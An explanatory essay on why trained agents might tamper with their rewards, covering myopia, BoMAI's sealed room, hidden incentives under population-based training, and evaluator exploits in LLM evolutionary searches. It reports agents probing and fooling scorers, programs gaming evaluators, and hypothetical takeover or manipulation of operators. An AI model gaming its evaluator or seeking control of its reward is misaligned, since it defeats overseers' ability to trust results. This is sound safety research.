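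A network may also have an accurate model of where reward comes from and still choose its actions by something else. *Reward Function Design* discusses actor-critic agents, in which one part picks actions and another, the critic, learns to estimate how good they are. Such an agent generally evaluates a complicated plan using the critic's estimates, not the real reward function. Suppose the charger robot is such an agent and considers touching the wire of its voltage sensor. It may correctly predict that this would raise the reward. But its critic learned from thousands of dockings and may give a low estimate to any plan that ends far from the charger. The robot would then leave the wire alone, at least until it touched the wire by accident and the critic learned from the result.

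That accident may never happen. Turner's argument that training reinforces only what an agent has done is strong for an agent that learns purely by trial and error, but weaker for one that plans, because a planner can predict the result of an action it has never taken. The agent with the box, for example, worked out that a test would be worthwhile before it had ever covered the camera.

When the agent with the box runs a test, only its beliefs change. It still wants reward afterwards, so the information can only help. But if training is still adjusting a network's weights, a high reward for interfering may also change what the network wants. A network that cares about the state of the world could foresee this and decide not to run the test, for the same reason that Turner's rubbish-collecting agent leaves the button alone. The argument of Cohen and colleagues therefore requires an agent that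 already aims to get reward, whatever reward turns out to be, and is uncertain only about where it comes from.

Cohen thinks any agent that collects reward much better than a person could must be trying to collect it. That may hold for an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, but it is much less plausible for a narrow task such as chess, where an agent that aims only to win gets just as much reward.

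### Reward as evidence about something else

*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) questions whether an agent that learns from reward has to aim at it. In the standard theory, reward both corrects the agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to get. These two roles can be separate, as they are in perception. The signal from the retina corrects our estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the distance, not the signal. Similarly, a reward could be evidence about some hidden quantity that the agent really wants. The proposal is mainly about people and animals, but it also applies to AI.

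A rational agent of this kind wouldn't fake its own reward, because that would only give it misleading evidence. If it did receive a fake reward, the agent could discount it, as people discount an optical illusion once they know how it works.

Suppose the agent in the box example is now uncertain about what is valuable. It assigns probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that a good world is valuable and 0.2 to the hypothesis that a high number at the camera is valuable in itself. Holding up a card no longer helps it decide between them, because the number on the card will arrive as reward under both hypotheses. The probabilities therefore stay the same. With the same payoffs as before, working is worth 0.5 per step and interfering 0.2, so the agent keeps working however far ahead it plans.

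But the same calculation can lead the agent to interfere from the first step. If it starts with a probability of 0.6 that the number itself is valuable, interfering is worth 0.6 per step, and no later observation will correct the agent. This is the problem of the message and its meaning again. Treating reward as evidence removes the reason to run a test, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend entirely on its starting probabilities, which the designers have to get right.

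Cohen finds the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent receives no reward and tries to infer people's goals from what they do. It may correctly infer that people act to bring about things they want. It may also infer that people act in order to have records of their behaviour arrive at its computer, since their actions reliably have that effect. An agent that believed this would aim to control what arrives at the computer. However, Cohen thinks an inverse reinforcement learning agent might be more likely to dismiss the bad hypothesis from the start.

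The evidence also has to be good. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary value learning still reaches the right estimates if the reward signal is correct on average, at least for an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each situation. If the signal is systematically wrong, the estimates never become right, so an agent that wants to eat healthily but gets its signal from sugar will keep learning the wrong lesson. A simple value learner also can't discount a fake reward, because its update rule uses whatever reward it receives. To recognise a fake, an agent needs a model of where its signals come from.

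### Caring only about the near future

If a test is worthwhile only for agents that plan more than four steps ahead, the designers could build a myopic agent, one that cares about fewer steps. Cohen recommends myopia because it undermines the assumption that an agent gives up little by testing. A one-step test takes up a hundredth of the time that an agent with a hundred steps cares about, but a third of the time for an agent with three.

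Designers can also make an agent myopic by discounting, which means counting each step's reward at a fixed fraction γ of the reward one step earlier. The test still reduces reward by 0.3 now, while its later gains total 0.1 × (γ + γ² + …), or 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ). This exceeds 0.3 only if γ is above 0.75. Designers of reinforcement learning agents often choose values above 0.9, which would be far too high here.

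An agent with a short horizon can learn from everything that happened in earlier episodes and still care only about reward in the current one, but it will be bad at tasks that need long preparation. The time limit also has to hold. If a clock ends each episode after an hour, the agent may be able to break the clock, so Cohen thinks designers should ask how long that would take, as well as how long it would take to seize power.

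Myopia also doesn't stop an agent that already believes the camera hypothesis. Once the agent gives that hypothesis a probability above one half, interfering is worth more to it than working, even if it cares about only a single step. It might reach this belief without running a test, for instance if a curtain blew across the lens one day and it learned from what followed.

Cohen doubts that an agent that couldn't take over would tamper with its reward, because people would notice and shut it down. The risk of shutdown gives an agent with a long horizon a good reason to hold back, but it matters less to a myopic agent if the shutdown would come after its episode. The OpenAI agents that investigated their scorer in July 2026 could not have kept control of it for long, and they tried to fool it anyway. So myopia makes the worst outcome less likely, but small, quick kinds of tampering may still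 be attractive.

MONA, a recent method developed by DeepMind, tries to keep the benefits of long-term planning by leaving the planning to people. The agent learns to maximise its immediate reward plus a person's approval of the step it has just taken, and the person considers whether that step will be useful later. David Lindner discusses the method on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research.

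Suppose an agent can earn 10 points by tampering, but only after a preparatory step that earns nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the preparation credit for the 10 points. MONA doesn't, so the agent will prepare only if the person approves. Lindner expects people will often disapprove because the preparation looks strange for the task, even if they don't recognise the trick. MONA can't prevent tampering that takes just one step, since the reward arrives immediately.

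### A sealed room

Another approach is to keep the agent from affecting the outside world until it can no longer gain reward by doing so. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a relative of AIXI that maximises reward only within the current episode. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types in replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

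Suppose BoMAI thought of a way to persuade the operator to take over a power station. The operator couldn't carry out the plan until the door opened, and by then every reward for the episode would be settled, so BoMAI would gain nothing from it. BoMAI may still try to manipulate the operator into giving high rewards, but only while both are in the room.

To learn, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more, and it does it less as its uncertainty shrinks. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, assuming that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities it considers. To meet this assumption, BoMAI has to consider so many possible worlds that nobody could run it in practice.

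A form of the camera hypothesis arises even in a sealed room. After the operator types in a reward, the computer stores it in a memory cell. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is the content of this cell, which somebody could change after the door opens. If nobody has tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the past as well as the true one. BoMAI would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would alter the cell.

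Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior, multiplying each model's weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the memory the model uses to predict an episode's events. A model that covers only the room can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, while a model in which outside events affect the reward must track both. Suppose the two models need 100 and 110 units of memory and are otherwise equal. With β = 0.5, the room-only model has 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much weight as the other. With β = 0.1, it has ten billion times as much.

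Cohen and colleagues proved that if β is small enough, BoMAI will very probably reach a point after which it always uses a model that gives it no reason to influence the outside world. The result depends on the assumption that every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous feature needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence is that successful programs on a public set of test tasks used more memory in larger environments, which is only loosely related to that assumption. The result also requires that the room lets no information out and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It doesn't guarantee that BoMAI is safe in its early episodes, and they put the word "asymptotically" in their title to make that clear.

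BoMAI may also give bad advice, because it earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are true. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if a plan turns out to be faulty, a team could go back in and ask for the best arguments against the next one. They consider such failures tolerable because people can keep adjusting the system until it works. That seems right for advice that people can check before they follow it. If they can't check it, a convincing mistake could still cause a disaster outside, even though the sealed room removes BoMAI's reason to cause one.

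Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model predicts and asks a human mentor when every option looks bad. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even very advanced systems that only imitate people would be unlikely to cause human extinction.

### What a network could learn in context

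A network with fixed weights could meet several of the six assumptions by learning in context, but only if it observes its reward or something it treats as a sign of success. A chatbot that receives no reward from its users might treat the words "perfect, that's great" as such a sign. Cohen points out that it could then have a reason to interfere with what its microphone picks up. A charger robot with fixed weights that observes neither reward nor a substitute has nothing to form such hypotheses about.

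Language models can form hypotheses about where a score comes from, as some agents did when they investigated their scorer. But the evidence that networks seek information rationally comes from much simpler tasks, such as the slot-machine problems Duan and colleagues used.

A network's bias for or against the camera hypothesis depends on its training. Suppose engineers train a network in simulated rooms. In one room out of five, the reward follows the camera even when a card covers the lens, and in the other four it follows the box. If training works perfectly, the network will start each new room as if the camera hypothesis had a probability of 0.2. With the payoffs from the earlier example, it will run the test whenever it has more than four steps. In ordinary training nobody covers the lens, so the scores fit both hypotheses equally well, but a language model may already have read about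 people and programs that tamper with scores.

How easily a network can run a test depends on what it can do. A model that only answers questions has few ways to experiment, while one that can run commands may be able to read the scoring program. Learning in context doesn't by itself give a network lasting control of its reward or the ability to defeat people who want to stop it. Those depend on its access and general ability, and breaking into a company's computers is much easier than keeping control while everyone tries to switch the system off.

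A network could meet all six assumptions and still use what it learns for some purpose other than getting reward. Training on slot machines favours networks that use what they know about reward to get more of it, but a language model may learn that cheating succeeds and still decline to cheat, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments.

Testers could check whether an agent behaves as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect by giving it a harmless way to find out if its score follows the task or the display, then varying the number of steps in each episode. If the agent weighs what it would learn against what it would give up to learn it, it should run the test early in long episodes and skip it in short ones. An agent that only repeats what worked before has no reason to treat long and short episodes differently, unless its training happened to reward it for doing so.

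## How the training method changes an agent's incentives

BoMAI is myopic by design, so that it has no reason to influence the world outside its room. But whether a trained agent acts myopically depends on the whole training procedure, not just on the reward it learns from. Putting a search around a myopic learner may produce far-sighted behaviour even though the score is unchanged.

Suppose the charger robot trains in a room that nobody tidies between episodes, and a box blocks the shortest route to the charger. The robot normally docks four times per episode, earning one point each time. If it pushes the box aside, it docks only three times in that episode but can dock five times in every later one. Over ten episodes, moving the box in the first earns 3 + 9 × 5 = 48 points instead of 40. A learner whose updates count only the current episode's reward will still learn to leave the box alone,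 because pushing it earns 3 points in that episode and leaving it earns 4.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three stages that an incentive can reach. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. The robot's incentive to move the box is present but hidden. Training on the total score over ten episodes would reveal it, though a robot too weak to push the box still wouldn't pursue it.

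The "auto-induced distributional shift" in the title is a change an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such changes can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm prevents collisions it warns about. But if a company scores a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. The company may be unknowingly relying on the second incentive to stay hidden.

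Even with the incentive hidden, the recommender may still change its readers' tastes by accident. Hiding the incentive also doesn't give the recommender a reason to keep their tastes as they are, which Krueger and colleagues think is often an advantage, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

### Copying the best fifth

The search method in this study is population-based training. Several learners train side by side, each in the usual way, for a fixed number of steps called the interval. The training program then ranks them, overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as its step size. The copies include the weights, so this outer loop can spread a behaviour directly.

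The first test is a prediction task with no inputs. At each step the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both then gives a total squared error of 2 per step on average. Guessing slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the error but reduces the next step's error by 1, so a learner that always did this would average only about 1.25. Gradient descent on the current error doesn't learn to do this, because the reduction at each step depends on the learner's previous guess for the second number. The gradient therefore keeps pulling the current guess back to zero.

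### A game against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other (defecting), but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learner plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe. The table gives the learner's reward.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
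| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. Always defecting gives a reward of −½ per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The learners used a simple policy gradient with a discount factor of zero, so their updates counted only the current reward. A myopic learner should defect, which passes the test. Cooperating fails because it stands for any sacrifice that changes future conditions, including driving away readers who are hard to predict.

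Learners without an outer loop passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training and a large population, they often failed, though nobody had changed the reward or the loss. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the game and found that far-sighted behaviour required a large enough population and short intervals between rounds of copying. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the program to copy, and shorter intervals give the program more chances to copy it.

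Learners cooperated even when the interval was a single step and the program ranked them on that step's reward alone, so the outer loop's longer time horizon is not the only reason it matters. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The example leaves out the learners' own updates, so behaviour changes only through copying. The table shows a longer run under the same rules.

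| Round | First learner | Second learner | Other three | What the program copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | First over second |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Second over first |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over first |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over first |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over second |
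| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over second |

From round 7 all five learners cooperate again. A defector beats the others only once, right after a round of cooperation, and then its own defection lowers its reward. The program never checks more than one step back, but a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards.

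A longer time horizon is also enough by itself to produce cooperation. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximised the total reward of an interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. Defecting gains ½ on the first step but loses 1 on the second, so it lowers the total reward over two steps.

The correlation between past and present actions can cause failures even with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, which just estimates the average reward of each action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But a Q-learner mostly repeats whichever action it currently rates higher. It therefore defects mostly after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates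 mostly after cooperating, which earns 0. This can pull the two estimates together, and in 10 of 30 runs the learner kept cooperating most of the time.

These failures needed a contrived start, in which the researchers gave each learner an invented memory of having defected twice in a row and fixed its previous action as cooperation. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The failures are still a useful warning that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopia, even though it appears to.

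The algorithm also matters outside these tests. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that when a supervisor overrides an agent's actions, some algorithms learn as if nobody had intervened, while others learn to avoid the interventions.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, in which learners rotate through copies of the environment, whereas normally each stays in its own copy. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next reward of whichever learner arrives after it.

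In the example with five learners, this reverses the outcome. Suppose every learner moves to the next environment after each round. The defector moves to an environment where another learner has just cooperated, and gets another ½. A cooperator takes over the environment the defector spoiled, gets −1 and comes last. If ties are broken the same way as before, all five learners are defecting after six rounds of copying.

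In the experiments, context swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen in learners without an outer loop, and it prevented all the Q-learning failures. It was least effective with ten learners and an interval of one step, when the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and a small neural network predicts what that reader will click and chooses the article for the top position. Seeing an article there increases that type of reader's interest in similar ones. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how interesting they found the top article.

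They trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Every ten steps, population-based training replaced the recommenders that predicted least accurately with copies of those that predicted most accurately. It didn't tune any settings, so any difference between the two conditions came from the copying.

Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop, but the readers also changed faster, and their interests ended up further from where they had started. Faster learning doesn't fully explain this, because recommenders with an outer loop had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones without it when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, though less when it was below. Perhaps only fairly good recommenders can benefit from a more predictable audience.

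The simulation is crude, and its readers change under any recommender because the researchers designed them that way. In most runs, a single type of reader eventually made up nearly the whole audience. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how much a real news site changes its readers. It does show that selecting for accuracy can increase the change, even though nobody rewarded the recommenders for causing it.

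Context swapping failed here. With population-based training, it had little effect on how fast or how far the readers changed, and without population-based training, it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this task because the 20 audiences become increasingly different, so what works for one may not work for the next. In the game, by contrast, every copy of the environment had the same rules and differed only in the last action.

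### Who gets the benefit

In an online discussion with Demski, a commenter called Ofer argued that evolutionary algorithms are less likely than gradient descent to produce completely myopic models, at least when a model's behaviour affects what it later trains on.

In Ofer's example, a model first has to predict random labels, so no weights can improve its predictions. However, a large value of one weight leads to predictions that make the next examples easier. Gradient descent does not favor increasing this weight, because it doesn't reduce the first error or directly affect the second prediction. Ofer thought an evolutionary algorithm would increase it, because models with a large value would do better on the second round.

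Demski asked why the models with the large weight would do better than the others. If the whole population faces the same examples, the second round becomes easier for every model, including those that did nothing to make it easier. The models with the large weight therefore have no advantage and don't become more common. Ofer agreed that the example was wrong and withdrew the argument.

Krueger and colleagues' evolutionary outer loop did produce far-sighted behaviour, but each of their learners had its own environment, so a learner that cooperated received the benefit itself.

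The robot and its box show both cases. If ten robots share a room and one pushes the box aside, it scores 3 in that episode while the others score at least 4. Afterwards all ten score 5. The robot that moved the box falls behind once and never gets ahead, so selection works against it. If each robot has its own room, the one that moved its box scores 5 from the second episode on, and the rest still score 4. A program that ranks the robots after the second episode will copy the one that moved its box. If the program ranks them after the first episode, it will remove that robot and copy another into its room, where the floor is already clear.

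So knowing that a training method is evolutionary isn't enough to tell whether it will favour far-sighted behaviour. Context swapping works by making separate environments more like Demski's shared one. Using recorded data removes the incentive. Demski pointed out that when a trading program trains on past prices, its own trades can't affect them. The incentive may appear once the program trades for real and its owners keep whichever version earns most.

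*Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, by Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), combines the two processes differently. All its agents share one network, and each has a short list of numbers, its "gene", that makes it behave differently. Selection, the outer loop, acts on the total reward from one full episode, while a master agent learns by policy gradient from its own experience and the other agents'. If the simulator resets after each episode, nothing an agent does can increase its reward in a later one, so the outer loop can't reveal any incentive that extends beyond one episode.

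### Language models inside an evolutionary search

Many recent systems put a language model inside an evolutionary search. In the best-known one, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), Gemini models write computer programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The system then selects programs from a database to include in later prompts, where the models try to improve them. The candidates in this search are the programs. The language models make informed changes to them in place of random mutations, and the models' own weights stay fixed.

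For many mathematical problems, the programs are search methods. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. The programs therefore share an environment in Demski's sense. Suppose the best object so far scores 10. One program finds an object that scores 11 but that later programs can't improve, while another finds one that scores only 10.8 but that the next program could easily bring to 12. The first program gets the higher score, and if a later program improves on the second program's object, the later program gets the credit for that gain.

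A program whose code is easy to improve can get part of the benefit through its descendants, which tend to score well and carry much of the same code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to coding agents that rewrite themselves. Each new agent joins an archive if it works and can still edit code. The search prefers parents with high scores and few children, but any agent in the archive can be selected, so a mediocre one can become a useful ancestor much later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a test of real programming tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent, though the underlying language model did not change.

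An agent's place in this system depends on its own score, so a change that helps only its descendants gives it little immediate advantage. Designers could instead score agents by their descendants' results, which would reward useful preparation but might also reward agents for passing on ways to cheat on the test.

In *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends this work, a "meta agent" sees the whole archive with its test results and proposes changes meant to improve future performance, possibly many generations later. It can also change how it makes these proposals. Because the designers have made looking ahead part of its task, the long-term incentive doesn't have to arise through selection, and an analysis of which agents get copied would miss the most obvious source of far-sighted behaviour.

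*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025; a different Wang and Su) adds training to the search. At each step, the system draws 32 programs from its database and has one language model write 16 revisions of each. Early checks give a fixed penalty to answers with obvious faults, such as leaving the program unchanged, and the evaluator scores the rest. Valid programs can become parents in later steps. The system uses the scores to update the model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares answers within a group.

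Training helped a model with 1.5 billion weights at the task of fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The sum averaged 2.35 after 200 steps with training, but only 2.10 after 600 steps without it. The trained model was also better at improving programs for problems it hadn't trained on. But when every attempt started from the original program instead of the growing database, training did worse than using the database without training.

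This model resembles the player that meets its own past actions, since it may later have to improve programs it wrote itself. But the reward for a revision depends only on that revision's score, and GRPO compares it with 15 other revisions of the same parent. If an earlier answer produced a parent that adds 0.2 to the score of every revision, the group's average also rises by 0.2, so no revision gains an advantage. The incentive to write good starting points exists, but this comparison seems to keep it out of the training signal.

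An outer loop could reveal the model's incentive to prepare its database. If engineers ran many copies of ThetaEvolve, each with its own database, and repeatedly copied the model from the most successful run, a model that prepared its database well would be more likely to be copied. The researchers took one small step of this kind when they tested a saved version of the model from the best of their training runs. Choosing once among so few runs is very weak selection, but it shows how easily a project can come to include an outer loop without anyone calling it one.

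*PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A small "advisor" chooses which idea to try, a stronger model writes the code, and only the advisor is trained. Early in the search, the advisor gets credit for ideas that beat the group's average. Later, the credit gradually shifts to ideas that improve the best result in a sample of several.

Suppose three ideas lead to programs that score 10, 9 and 2. The early rule subtracts the average score, 7, from each, giving credits of +3, +2 and −5. The later rule, applied to all three together, first gives each idea the amount by which the best score would fall without it, which is 1 for the first idea and 0 for the others. It then subtracts the average of these credits, ⅓, leaving the second idea with −⅓. The second idea's program scores 9 in both cases, but the early rule makes the advisor more likely to propose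 such ideas, while the later rule makes it less likely. Both rules assign credit before later programs have built on the ideas.

One of the advisor's tasks was to improve a recommender for short videos. The evaluator scored candidates on recorded histories, so, unlike on the simulated news site, no candidate could raise its score by changing what people like. If a company used the same search to choose recommenders by live clicks, they would have an incentive to change what people like, and each recommender with its own group of users would be in the same position as a learner with its own environment.

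These searches also spread tricks that fool the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in its evaluators, and a user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a program that created a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports a simulator that used figures supplied by the program to calculate the cost of sending data, so a program could make its plan look cheap. Running the program again gave the same false cost. In the worst run on another task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all shared one exploit.

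An exploit like this spreads because it earns extra points for the program that contains it, and that program's descendants inherit it. A program that tampered with the shared evaluator to raise every program's score would gain no advantage over the others. But a language model could still tamper for other reasons, just as the OpenAI agents took risks to collect information for their group.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a separate AI agent reads each program that passes evaluation, and the search does not use suspected cheats as parents. This stops an exploit from spreading if the reviewer notices it. Abandoning evolution would not be enough to prevent cheating, because in the comparison by tokens, generating many independent programs and keeping the best would also have selected a cheat on one of its tasks.

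### Checks for a combined system

Someone who has to judge such a system can start with three questions:

- **Who is compared with whom?** Look for every point at which a program or a person keeps one version and drops another, including engineers who pick the best of several runs. Then find out whether the competitors share users, a database or an evaluator, or each have their own.
- **Over what period?** Compare the period that counts in a learner's own updates with the time between selections, and with how long its effects on the environment last. A reset protects only against effects that it actually undoes.
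- **Who receives the benefit?** Let one competitor make the change, such as moving the box, and see whose scores rise. If only its own score or its descendants' scores rise, selection can favour the change. If everyone's scores rise equally, selection has no reason to, although a model that plans ahead may still make the change.
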